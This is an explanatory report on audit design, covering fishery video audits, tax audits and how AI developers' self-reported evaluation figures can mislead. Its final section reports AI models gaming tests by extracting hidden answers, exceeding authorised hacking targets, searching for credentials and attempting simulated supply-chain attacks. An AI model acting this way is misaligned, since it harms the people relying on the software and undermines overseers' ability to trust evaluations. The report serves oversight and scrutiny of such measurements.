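An auditor can also encourage declarants to correct their own reports. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) identified two advantages of self-reporting: the authority doesn't have to detect those who come forward, and they face a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one.

The charge for coming forward has to be slightly lower than the expected penalty for staying silent. In the running example with an audit rate of 25%, a silent misreporter expects to pay 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, so the authority could charge 1.2 for a voluntary correction. That still exceeds the gain of 1, so nobody profits from misreporting and then confessing. But anyone who has already misreported does better to come forward. If 100 of 1,000 declarants come forward, the authority needs 225 audits instead of 250.

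If the authority asked declarants who confessed only to repay the gain, they could misreport and wait to see whether the auditor selected them. They would keep the gain if they weren't selected and lose nothing by confessing if they were. The authority's offer to accept confessions should therefore expire before the auditor draws the sample. But a charge for corrections discourages declarants from looking for their own honest mistakes, so an authority may want to accept small corrections free of charge.

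Self-reporting can also change when inspections should take place. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models a firm whose compliance is a lasting condition that breaks down or recovers at random times, depending on the firm's efforts. In the best scheme, inspections take place at predictable intervals and are suspended while the firm admits that it is not complying. Predictable inspections are probably less harmful here because the firm can't restore compliance overnight. Inspectors need surprise checks for a fisher who can report truthfully one day and falsely the next.

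### Why escalation deters

Spot audits appear to be a weak deterrent. If the auditor opens 50 of the fishing company's 1,000 records and fines the company only for the false ones among them, each false record has a 5% chance of being fined. To deter false reporting, the fine per record would have to be more than 20 times the gain from falsifying it.

Escalation changes this. If a single false record leads the auditor to open all 1,000, the company pays for every record it falsified.

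| False records | Chance that the sample contains one | Fine needed without escalation | Fine needed with escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20 × gain | 20 × gain |
| 3 | 14% | 20 × gain | 7 × gain |
| 10 | 40% | 20 × gain | 2.5 × gain |
| 30 | 79% | 20 × gain | 1.3 × gain |

With 30 false records, the company faces the full bill about four times in five, although the auditor planned to open only one record in 20. Escalation does nothing to deter a single false record, so it works best when misreporting is profitable only on a large scale. The table's figures hold only if the auditor recognises every false record they open. If all the records had a small bias, the auditor would instead escalate after a failed test of the mean discrepancy.

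A full check can also act as a penalty if the company has to spend weeks producing documents. Suppose it costs the company €40,000, and the spot audit has a 40% chance of triggering it for a dishonest company and a 1% chance for an honest one. The expected cost is €16,000 for the dishonest company and €400 for the honest one. This difference helps deter under-reporting even when the auditor can't prove intent, but the auditor should compensate honest companies if the burden is heavy.

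The auditor needs enough capacity to carry out the threat of a full check. With staff for 20 full checks a year, an auditor can fully check every company that fails an initial check if only ten fail. If 400 fail, each has a one in 20 chance of a full check, and misreporting may be profitable for all of them. Deterrence can therefore work well while most declarants are honest but break down once many start to cheat.

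### When penalties are too small

If the law caps the penalty at €100,000 and misreporting gains €500,000, no audit rate is high enough to deter it. A company also can't lose more than it has. If it has €1 million, half of which came from misreporting, the detection probability has to exceed 50%. A company that was bankrupt before it misreported can lose only the gain, or nothing if it has already spent the money.

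Segerson and Tietenberg (1992), in *The Structure of Penalties in Environmental Enforcement*, observed that US environmental penalties had increasingly targeted employees and officers as well as firms. Personal penalties can deter an executive whose company is nearly insolvent. Losing a licence can be a harsher penalty than a capped fine, but the threat does little to deter a company that is about to close.

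An authority that cannot use fines may be able to reward honesty instead. In *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, Ahmadzadeh (2026) analysed a model in which neither side can pay the other. If the authority can fully commit to its plan, it inspects an intermediate group of declarants at random and gives them better terms when an inspection confirms their reports.

Some gains are too large for any realistic penalty to outweigh, such as the profit when a false safety report lets a company sell a product worth billions. In von Stengel's model, the most valuable violation may be the last in a series of thefts, which gives the thief enough nuclear material for a bomb. The inspector's best schedule doesn't depend on the size of that reward, but only because the model assumes that the penalty rises in proportion to it. If the penalty were capped, the probability of detection would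 have to rise with the reward.

It may be easier to reduce the gain from under-reporting. A regulator can require the audit before it approves the product, so that a company whose report fails never earns money from the product. This matters most when the harm can't be undone, since a penalty paid afterwards compensates nobody. However, the audit has to be good enough to detect under-reporting, and it delays approval.

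### A few large declarants

Most of these models suit a tax authority that faces thousands of similar taxpayers. Few companies develop the most advanced AI models, and auditing 20% of five companies would mean auditing one a year. If the auditor never picks the same company twice in a row, a company that has just been audited can safely misreport the following year. It is better to check a random share of every company's figures each year, so that every company always faces a check. Escalation can then expose widespread misreporting.

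Large declarants can also put pressure on the auditor. A government may hesitate to ruin a company that employs thousands of people or supplies government departments, and the company will take this into account. A moderate penalty can deter more than a huge one if companies expect only the moderate one to be enforced. The auditor may also have its own reasons to ignore under-reporting.

### When honest disclosure is costly

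Publicity can hurt those who report honestly. Suppose a company reports 20 safety incidents and loses customers, while a competitor with as many incidents reports two and earns praise. The competitor gains from under-reporting by keeping its customers. If honest disclosure would cost it €10 million and exposure would cost it €30 million, the probability of detection has to exceed one in three for honest reporting to cost less. If the public treats all bad news much the same, so that exposure costs only €12 million, that probability has to exceed 83%.

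A discount for self-correction doesn't help much here, because the authority can reduce its own sanction but not the public's reaction. The authority could instead receive the detailed figures in confidence, or publish how closely each company's declarations match the audited values. A company that accurately reported 20 incidents would score better on that measure than one that declared two and concealed 18. Customers might still prefer the company with fewer reported incidents, particularly if few read the audit results.

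## What did random audits of fishers and taxpayers find?

About 200 boats fish with hooks and traps for halibut, sablefish, rockfish and other bottom-dwelling fish off British Columbia, Canada. Until 2006, each licence covered only certain species, and crews had to throw the rest back, often dead. Inspectors checked landings, but nobody knew how many fish crews had thrown back. The government told the industry to account for its whole catch or risk losing the fishery, and fishers helped design an audit they could afford. Stanley and colleagues compared the audit to a police radar trap, because it was meant to discourage misreporting more than to measure the catch.

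### How the British Columbia audit works

Each boat has a quota for every important species and can trade quota with other boats. A boat fishing for halibut also hooks yelloweye rockfish and needs yelloweye quota to cover them. A skipper who runs short has to buy more, so skippers have a reason to under-report.

The skipper logs how many fish of each species come up in each haul of the gear, including any the crew throws back. Cameras film the side of the boat where the fish come out of the water. Sensors on the winch, linked to GPS, record when and where the crew hauls the gear. A contractor checks all the sensor data against the log, so a skipper can't easily leave out a haul. The auditor therefore has a nearly complete list of hauls to sample from.

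When the boat returns, an independent observer weighs the catch, counts the rockfish and other species the boat was not targeting, and takes the logbook and the hard drive. Taking the logbook commits the skipper to the logged figures before anyone draws the sample. Within two weeks, a reviewer watches the video of about 10% of the trip's events (one for a trip of up to 14 events, two for 15 to 24, and so on) and counts the fish.

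The contractor then scores the log by how far it differs from the video and from the dockside count. Gravelle (2015) gives the scoring scale in *Validation of Catch Estimates for Select Species*.

| Score | Difference if there are fewer than 30 fish | Difference if there are 30 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | up to 2% |
| 9 | 1–3 fish | 2–10% |
| 8 | 4–6 fish | 10–20% |
| 7 | 7–9 fish | 20–30% |
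| 5 | 10–12 fish | 30–40% |
| 3 | 13–15 fish | 40–50% |
| 0 | more than 15 fish | more than 50% |

Scoring is lenient for small catches. A skipper who logs only three of six fish loses one point, the same as one who leaves out 9% of a large catch. But the outcome also depends on the boat's scores over the year, so small omissions can add up.

If the log passes, all of it becomes the official record of the catch at sea, including the 90% of events that nobody watched. If it fails badly enough, a government review board looks at the boat's history. The board can issue a warning, correct the log, or order a review of all the trip's video at the vessel's expense. It can also require an observer on the next trip, also at the vessel's expense.

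A skipper could also log the fish honestly and then dump some before reaching port. The dockside count guards against this, because a boat that logged 100 rockfish has to land 100. Crews must keep every rockfish they catch, partly because most would die if thrown back and partly because reviewers can't always tell the species apart on video.

The dockside count matters most where fish of one species differ greatly in price. Ministry for Primary Industries' *Using EM to Document Snapper Discards*, a report from New Zealand, describes British Columbia's live quillback rockfish trade, in which a live, plate-sized fish fetches ten times as much per kilogram as one that is dead, small or large. A crew with a quota in kilograms would gain by dumping the less valuable fish on the way home. Boats that target sablefish or dogfish land so many more fish that counting them all would cost too much, so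 the programme accepts some risk of dumping on those boats.

### What the audit found in 2008/09

In *Independent Validation of the Accuracy of Yelloweye Rockfish Catch Estimates*, Stanley, Olsen and Fedoruk (2009) tested the programme in its third year on yelloweye rockfish. Reviewers had watched 2,968 of the fleet's 24,916 fishing events.

| What they compared | Logbooks | Independent figure |
|---|---|---|
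| Fish caught in the 2,968 reviewed events | 8,099 | 8,101, counted on video |
| Fish caught by the whole fleet | 72,384 | 72,152, counted at the dock |
| Fish caught by the whole fleet | 72,384 | 71,666, estimated from video |

They calculated the last figure by multiplying the average catch per reviewed event by the number of events, separately for each part of the fleet. Its 95% interval is wide, from 52,440 to 94,398 fish, because most hauls bring up few or no yelloweye but some bring up many. If the true catch was at the top of that range, the logs left out 23% of it, so the estimate alone can't rule out serious under-reporting.

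The interval is probably also too narrow, because the calculation treats events as independent when hauls from the same trip tend to be alike. Reviewers also noted that 369 of the roughly 8,100 fish they identified as yelloweye might have been canary rockfish, a similar species.

The comparison within the reviewed events is much stronger evidence, because it checks each log entry against the video of the same haul. The difference estimator from the section on small biases would correct the logged total by only about 17 fish. Its margin of error depends on how much the logs and the video disagreed haul by haul, which can't be worked out from the totals. The logged and video totals matched to within two fish partly by luck, because the logs were 44 fish too low in the outer coastal waters and 42 too high in the inner ones.

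These figures also suggest that few skippers were exploiting the stacked tolerances. If many had been, the logs would have fallen short of the video, and the dockside count short of the logs. The shortfalls were only 0.02% and 0.3%. Fishers on the design team had expected this, saying that it was hard enough to pass with an honest log and that they wouldn't risk a failure for a few fish.

The video estimates and logs agreed less closely for parts of the fleet. For halibut boats, the video estimate was 13% below the logs. Stanley and colleagues describe the differences as more modest where the video estimate was higher, but for rockfish boats in outer waters it was 20% above the logs, at 16,991 fish against 14,159. The logged figure is still well within the wide interval for that group, and the dockside count agreed with the logs.

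### Trips and events that nobody could review

Reviewers saw no video from 80 of the 1,274 trips, or 6%. On some trips the equipment had broken down, and on others, especially in the early years, the crew hadn't switched it on. Seventeen trips carried an observer instead of cameras, which may account for some of the 80.

The 6% gap in video coverage matters because it may not be random. A skipper who plans to throw rockfish overboard has a reason to make the camera fail on that trip. The average trip caught about 57 yelloweye. If the crews on all 80 trips without usable video caught twice what they logged and discarded the rest at sea, about 4,500 fish would be missing, or 6% of the fleet's catch, and neither the dockside count nor the video sample would have shown it. Under British auditing standards, trips without usable video would count as wrong.

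Reviewers also couldn't watch some individual events, for instance because of slime on the lens, and drew another event from the same trip instead. Substitution is risky because a skipper could spoil the video of a falsified haul and have an accurately reported one reviewed in its place. Nobody recorded how often substitution happened until 2011, when the contractor began keeping records. Gravelle analysed the first year of them.

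In 2011/12, reviewers replaced 104 events and reviewed 2,023. They made 50 of the replacements because of data gaps, poor images or poor lighting at night, which Gravelle judged could conceivably reflect tampering. These 50 replacements involved 33 boats, most of them only once. Two boats had four or more data gaps each. Gravelle found little evidence that tampering was distorting the sample, but recommended watching those two boats.

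That conclusion seems right for the fleet, but the thesis makes the repeat cases look milder than they are. It reports the suspicious gaps as 2–3% of all the events those two boats fished, although only events drawn by the auditor can be rejected. For one of the boats, four draws failed and 19 succeeded. Another boat had three data gaps and four successful reviews. An ordinary electrical fault could explain either record, but both would justify a full review.

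Gravelle also found a sign that the reviewed events were not typical. Scaling up the video sample gave an estimate of 11,019 canary rockfish kept by the fleet, with a 95% interval of 8,947 to 13,225. The logs recorded 15,444, and the dockside count was 15,535. Misidentification on video explained little of this gap, because the logs and the video roughly agreed on the reviewed events. Instead, logged catches were larger in the events that were not reviewed, at 0.89 canary rockfish per event compared with about 0.66 in those that were. Because the official figures were higher than the video estimate, the gap is not evidence of under-reporting, but it suggests a problem with the sample or the way it was scaled up.

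Gravelle left the difference unexplained. One possible cause is the selection rule. Reviewers watch one event from a five-event trip and one from a 14-event trip, so each event on the shorter trip is nearly three times as likely to be selected. The estimate does not correct for this. If boats on longer trips caught more canary rockfish per event, the estimate would be too low even if the draws were fair. The replaced events could also have contributed, but only if they averaged four or five canary rockfish each, about five times the fleet's average. Their logbook entries would show whether they did.

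The audit did find some unreported discards. Reviewers saw crews throw back 29 canary rockfish, none of which were recorded in the logs. Scaled up to the whole fleet, that is about 260 fish, or 0.7% of the quota. For bocaccio, a rarer rockfish, the video showed seven discards and the logs recorded one. The difference for the whole fleet was about a quarter of a tonne, which would be nearly 5% of the quota then planned for bocaccio.

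Sometimes the video was probably the less accurate record. Rockfish boats logged 699 discarded lingcod but reviewers counted 323, although their totals for lingcod caught were nearly equal. Gravelle attributes the gap to crews bringing the fish aboard, measuring them and throwing them back where the camera couldn't see. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *The commercial groundfish integration program*, crews must hold each fish in front of a measuring board, in view of the camera, before releasing it.

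Most of these assessments come from people close to the programme. Stanley worked for the government department that runs it and supervised Gravelle's thesis. They published unfavourable results as well as favourable ones, but a review by outsiders would be more convincing.

Cameras alone may not be enough to make logs accurate. In the New Zealand trial, four skippers of snapper trawlers reported discards of undersized fish at 70–80% of the amount estimated from video. Another reported about 30%. That crew had sorted fish below deck and mixed species together, so poor record-keeping might explain the shortfall. According to the trial's report, the figures should improve with regular feedback, which British Columbia's skippers had been getting for years.

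### What the audit costs, and what a skipper risks

Stebbins (2011), who worked for the monitoring contractor, estimated in *Catch Accounting using Integrated Monitoring and an Audit Approach* that the audit cost about 200 Canadian dollars per day at sea, or 3% of the value of the catch. Reviewing all the video would cost about $500 a day, and carrying observers instead would cost about $800. The fleet spent roughly 11,000 days a year at sea, so the audit saved about $3.3 million a year compared with full review.

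Reviewing ten times as much video would make the programme only two and a half times as expensive, because the boats need cameras and dockside checks either way. If the cost of review is proportional to the amount of video, the 10% sample accounts for only about $33 of the $200 a day. The industry asked whether the audit rate could fall to 5%. On that assumption, the change would save about $17 a day, or 8%, but halve a dishonest skipper's risk on many trips. It would save nothing on trips of up to 14 events, unless some of those trips were not reviewed at all.

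If a skipper falsifies one event on a 14-event trip, the auditor has a 1 in 14 (7%) chance of drawing it. If the skipper does this on ten such trips, there is about an even chance that the auditor never draws a false event. Falsifying seven of the 14 events raises the risk to 50% on a single trip.

Whether a 7% risk deters under-reporting depends on the gain and the penalty. Suppose a skipper leaves 20 yelloweye out of the log. The fish weigh about 3 kg each and sold for about $4.50 a kilogram, so the skipper saves $270 if quota costs as much as the fish are worth. On a nine-day trip, full review would cost about $2,700 more than the usual audit, so a one-in-14 chance of it has an expected cost of only about $190. If the board also orders an observer for the next nine-day trip, the expected cost rises to about $580, which is more than the skipper saves. The threat of an observer may therefore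 matter more than the threat of full review. Quota can be worth more than the fish, though, if a boat without it has to stop fishing for halibut.

### The Danish tax experiment

Auditors in British Columbia can compare a skipper's log with a film of the same fish. Tax auditors have equally good records for some kinds of income but almost none for others. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues ran an experiment with the Danish tax authority to measure how much this difference matters (*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, 2011).

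A Danish study took a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who filed tax returns. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and left the other half unaudited. Employers, banks and pension funds report directly to the authority what they pay each person, and the authority prints these amounts on the return before the taxpayer sees it. The taxpayer adds income that nobody else has reported, such as earnings from self-employment.

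The auditors found that people had evaded tax on about 0.3% of the income that third parties also reported, and on around 40% of self-reported income. Since third parties reported about 95% of all income, people had evaded tax on only about 2% of income overall.

These figures probably don't just reflect less honest people choosing self-employment, because the share of a person's income that was self-reported predicted evasion far better than characteristics such as sex or marital status did. Kleven and colleagues concluded that most Danes pay their taxes more because they are unable to cheat than because they are unwilling to.

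The following year, the researchers tested deterrence. People the authority had audited declared more income than those it had not, and nearly all of the increase was in self-reported income. The authority also sent letters to randomly chosen employees before they finalised their returns. Some letters said it would certainly audit the recipient, and others said it would audit half of the people who received that letter. Both kinds raised self-reported income, and the certain threat had the larger effect. Neither the audits nor the letters changed the income that third parties reported. This fits deterrence theory, because a threat can add little deterrence where taxpayers already expect the authority to notice a false figure.

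The 0.3% may be too low, because the experiment measured only the evasion that a thorough audit could find. If an employer pays part of a wage in cash and neither the employer nor the employee reports that part, the employer's record agrees with the employee's return, and an auditor may find nothing wrong.

### Random tax audits in the United States

The IRS has run its current programme of random audits, the National Research Program, since the 2001 tax year. Examiners gather what third parties have reported about a taxpayer, then decide which parts of the return need checking. For individual returns, the IRS now draws a smaller sample each year and combines several years to get a precise estimate.

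The IRS uses the results to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people and companies owe in tax and what they pay on time. In October 2024, it projected a gap of $696 billion for the 2022 tax year, or about 15% of the tax owed. Under-reporting on returns made up $539 billion of it. The IRS expected to collect some of the gap later, leaving $606 billion unpaid. The projection assumes that taxpayers complied about as well as in 2014–2016, so it can't show whether compliance has changed since then.

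For those earlier years, the IRS published the share of income that people misreported, according to how much it could learn from others.

| What the IRS receives from third parties | Income misreported |
|---|---|
| Full reports, with tax withheld, as for wages | 1% |
| Substantial reports but no withholding, as for pensions and dividends | 6% |
| Some reports, as for capital gains | 15% |
| Little or nothing, as for sole traders | 55% |

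The pattern matches the Danish one, but these percentages include an estimate of what examiners missed, so they depend partly on a statistical model.

The allowance can be large. After a study of 1976 returns, the IRS estimated that for every dollar of unreported income that examiners found without help from third-party reports, they missed another $2.28. It therefore multiplied such findings by 3.28, so about 70% of the resulting estimate was income that examiners had not found.

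The IRS later turned to detection-controlled estimation, which the economist Jonathan Feinstein developed. It relies on some examiners finding more than others on similar returns. If the best examiners find an average of $1,000 of unreported income per return and typical ones find $400 on comparable returns, typical examiners appear to catch 40% of what the best would. The analyst would then multiply their findings by 2.5. The actual model estimates evasion and detection together, and allows for differences between the returns. But it can't correct for evasion that even the best examiners miss, such as a hidden bank account.

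### Evasion that random audits missed

Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2021), in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, showed that random audits miss unreported income mostly among the rich. The share of income that examiners found unreported in these audits fell steeply at the very top of the distribution. The researchers compared these results with other enforcement data, including data from programmes in which taxpayers admitted to holding undeclared foreign accounts. Some of those taxpayers had earlier been randomly audited, and the examiners had rarely found the accounts.

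Random audits also missed much of the evasion through partnerships and similar businesses, which pay no income tax themselves and pass their profits on to the owners' returns. An examiner can confirm that an owner's return matches what the business reported, but has to audit the business too to find out whether it reported its profits correctly. The random audits of individuals usually didn't include the business.

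After correcting for this, Guyton and colleagues estimated that unreported income rises from 7% of true income in the bottom half of the distribution to more than 20% in the top 1%. About 6 percentage points of the top 1%'s figure are sophisticated evasion that random audits don't detect. They suggest that concealment has a fixed cost, such as lawyers' fees, that is worth paying only for people with a lot to hide and a fairly high risk of an ordinary audit. If so, more frequent ordinary audits could lead some rich taxpayers to hide their income better instead of reporting it.

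The exact figures are uncertain because nobody has directly measured the evasion that audits miss. *Income Inequality in the United States* (Auten and Splinter, 2024) attributes less of the undetected income to the top of the income distribution. That dispute doesn't affect the finding that random audits overlook hidden accounts.

A larger random sample would have given a more precise estimate of what examiners can find, but it would not have uncovered the hidden accounts. In British Columbia, a modest sample was enough to check the logs because cameras had filmed nearly every haul, and a reviewer could compare the footage with the logs fish by fish. Random audits work best when the auditor has an independent record of the same quantity, and the Danish results suggest that such a record also leads most people to report honestly before any audit.

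The record has to come from a source that is actually independent of the person or firm being checked. A partnership's report to the IRS counts as third-party reporting, but the taxpayer may control the partnership. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, with similarly poor results. Where no good record exists, an authority may do better to create one than to audit more often. For example, a US law passed in 2010 requires foreign banks to report accounts held by Americans.

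## What do AI developers report about their own evaluations, and how can the figures mislead?

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. When a developer evaluates its own model, it usually chooses the test, runs it, scores it and writes the summary. Outsiders rarely have an independent record to check the results against, such as the video that the auditors in British Columbia use.

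### What an evaluation result consists of

Suppose a developer runs a model five times on each of 40 hacking tasks and stores the 200 transcripts. A scoring program marks 60 runs as successes, so the developer reports a success rate of 30%. That figure depends on six things.

| Part of the result | In this example | How it can change the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | 40 hacking tasks | Harder tasks lower the success rate |
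| Model version | The version on sale | An earlier or cheaper version may do better or worse |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools and thinking time | Better tools can bring out more ability |
| Number of runs | Five per task | More runs reduce the role of luck |
| Scoring rule | The model must find a hidden password | The rule may accept a cheat or reject a valid solution |
| Summary figure | Share of runs that succeeded | Other summaries of the same runs give other numbers |

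Suppose the model attempted each of 40 tasks five times. It solved four tasks every time, 20 tasks twice each, and the other 16 never. The developer could truthfully report that the model reliably solves 10% of the tasks, that it succeeds on 30% of attempts, or that it solves 60% of the tasks within five attempts. An attacker who can keep trying cares most about the 60% figure.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it launched in September 2026, gives one-attempt and four-attempt success rates on a test of reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If Sol had a 55.9% chance of solving each task on every attempt, it would have solved 96% of them within four. It solved far fewer, so it must have done well on some tasks and consistently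 failed others.

The answers to a task set can also leak to the models being tested. Yang and colleagues checked nine leaderboard setups for possible leaks through training data, web searches during the test, and the test software itself. They couldn't rule out any of the three in any setup, and they confirmed leaks through the software in four. They did not establish that the leaks had raised any scores.

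### Safety figures that developers report about themselves

| Reported quantity | Direction that flatters the developer | How it can mislead without a false entry |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on dangerous tasks | Low | The model gets poor tools or few attempts |
| Refusal rate for harmful requests | High | The test uses crude requests that almost any model would refuse |
| Rate of misbehaviour, such as exceeding instructions | Low | The test rarely tempts the model to misbehave |
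| Uplift, or how much the model improves people's performance on a dangerous task | Low | Participants get too little time to learn to use the model |
| Number of incidents | Low | The definition is narrow, or the monitoring misses a lot |
| AI's share of the developer's own research | Low for regulators, high for investors | "Share" can mean lines of code written or decisions made |

Developers sometimes want a high score on dangerous tasks. OpenAI advertised Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and said that the model met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety rules. People who defend computer systems want a capable model, so a high score helps to sell it. Developers are probably most tempted to report a low figure when a model is close to a threshold that would delay its release or require costly safeguards.

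OpenAI ran ExploitBench without the safeguards that make the public version of the model refuse to write exploits. The 100% score is therefore closer to what someone who stole the model could get from it. With the safeguards on, the score would presumably have been far lower, and would have described what an ordinary user can get. Readers need to know whether a developer's reported score was measured with or without safeguards.

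### One model, two harnesses

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It gives the model its task and any tools, and controls how much the model can remember from one step to the next. Some of the clearest evidence of how much the harness affects results comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out by playing. Harnesses also affect safety tests, though ARC-AGI-3 isn't one.

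OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. That harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old moves, the model scored 38.3%.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, later tested Astra on a non-public set of games with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features the developer designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores.

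| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Neither column is wrong. The Standard harness column is better for comparing companies, and the other is better for finding out what Astra can do in practice.

OpenAI's launch table made a misleading comparison between two accurate scores, 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. Astra had used OpenAI's harness, which only a footnote mentioned, while Sol had used the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed this out and admitted that the outlet had earlier printed the comparison without the caveat. On the Standard harness, Astra leads Sol by 55 points, which is still a large lead but much smaller than the 92-point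 gap in the table.

A developer could make a model look less dangerous on a test of dangerous capabilities by choosing a weaker harness. The transcripts would be genuine and the arithmetic correct, so an auditor who only rescored the transcripts would find no discrepancy.

### What to do with runs in which the model cheated

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) published three results.

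| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the test's reliable range |

A model's measured success rate depends on how cheating is scored. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at long tasks, succeeding honestly in 30, cheating in 30 and failing in 40. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the cheating runs are excluded and 60% if cheating counts as success. A time horizon can vary even more, because it depends on the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%. If the rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, a modest change in scoring changes that length a lot.

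Counting cheating as failure is reasonable when the question is whether the model can do the work. But breaking into the scoring system also takes skill, and it would be odd for someone worried about hacking to record that as a plain failure. METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust.

METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, relying partly on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. So an outside assessment can depend on the developer's figures. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication, although METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone as a result.

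### Reporting the best of many results

In 2025 the most closely watched chatbot ranking was Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. As the paper discloses, several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competing developer.

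Choosing the highest score exaggerates quality even if nobody cheats. Suppose ten versions are equally good, and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points. The best of the ten scores will be about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high. Testing the chosen version again would remove this bias. If the versions differ in quality, part of the higher score is genuine, but it is useful to customers only if the company releases that version. Singh and colleagues found that the Arena didn't guarantee that companies would do so.

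A developer that tests several versions for dangerous capabilities and reports the lowest score makes the same error in the other direction. An auditor who checks the reported score against its transcripts won't notice, because the developer left out the other results.

OpenAI discloses that its launch scores are "the maximum at any effort". Reporting the maximum made little difference with the Provider Adapter harness, where Astra's six scores average 98.3% and the highest is 99.9%. But with the Standard harness, the average is 44.7% and the highest is 62.7%. For a dangerous capability, the maximum is arguably the right figure because an attacker would use the best setting.

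### The o3 result on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI said its o3 model could answer 25% of the questions in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, Epoch AI, the institute that created the test, found that the released model answered about 10% (Crouse 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

Chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap, which is about four standard errors with 180 problems in one test and 290 in the other. But the two tests differed in several ways. According to BusinessGhana, Epoch thought OpenAI might have used better supporting software, more computing time or a different set of problems. OpenAI had also published a lower figure in December that matched Epoch's. An OpenAI employee quoted by Candid.Technology said the released model was better optimised for speed and practical use than the one demonstrated. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less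 AGI than originally measured* reported that ARC Prize also found the released o3 much weaker than the preview.

These differences could plausibly account for the whole gap, so the case doesn't establish misreporting. It shows that a headline score can come from a model that isn't for sale. Epoch also wasn't a fully independent checker, because OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the commission, and that many of the mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know about it.

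### Figures that changed after publication

Several scores in OpenAI's announcement of Astra changed within hours of its launch on 3 September 2026. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back.

OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, supporting software and run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic, a competitor, so the original errors look more like haste than a plan to deceive. But readers couldn't judge the hallucination figures for themselves. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that Astra's system card, the technical report published with the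 model, didn't give the number of test items. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the difference between 4% and 2% is two answers out of 100, which could easily be luck, or 200 out of 10,000, which could not.

The score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 model on FrontierMath's hardest problems went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. These scores match 36, 32 and 34 correct answers out of 41. If there were 41 problems, a score of 83% has a standard error of about 6 points, so the table's single decimal place suggests much more precision than the test can give.

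One change concerned a dangerous capability. Sol's reported score on a version of ExploitBench built from recent software flaws rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI then said it was looking into restoring the lower figure, because the higher one came from a level of reasoning that customers couldn't buy. The table later showed 5.5% again. Both figures could be accurate, and 5.5% makes sense for customers comparing products. But 11.5% is more informative for judging risk, since OpenAI's staff, or someone who stole the model, might be able to use the higher level of reasoning.

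### Counting misbehaviour and incidents

OpenAI also gave Astra a hacking test that was difficult or impossible to complete within the permitted limits. Sol had gone beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra in 0%. By the rule of three, zero cases in 100 independent runs would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

Even a precise zero applies only to the situations tested. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reported that Astra attempted supply-chain attacks on simulated open-source maintainers in a different test, run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Such attacks slip malicious code into software that other people rely on. These attempts don't contradict OpenAI's result, because the conditions were different.

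A total can also hide an increase in one kind of misbehaviour. Socket describes a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times, compared with 73 times for Sol. If Sol attempted the same number of tasks, that improvement is too large to be due to chance. Yet Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did. A developer that published only the total would be reporting accurately but would omit the one kind of misbehaviour known to have become more common.

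The number of incidents depends on what counts as one. After an alert, the British institute, UK AISI, reviewed 122 runs from its own cyber tests and found 19 cases of an agent acting outside the permitted limits, in ten of the runs. A report could truthfully mention one security incident, ten runs or 19 actions. The cases occurred in nine of 43 runs by Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%) and one of 35 by GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). UK AISI counted two such actions by Sol. OpenAI reports the same number but takes it from UK AISI, so its report does not independently confirm the count.

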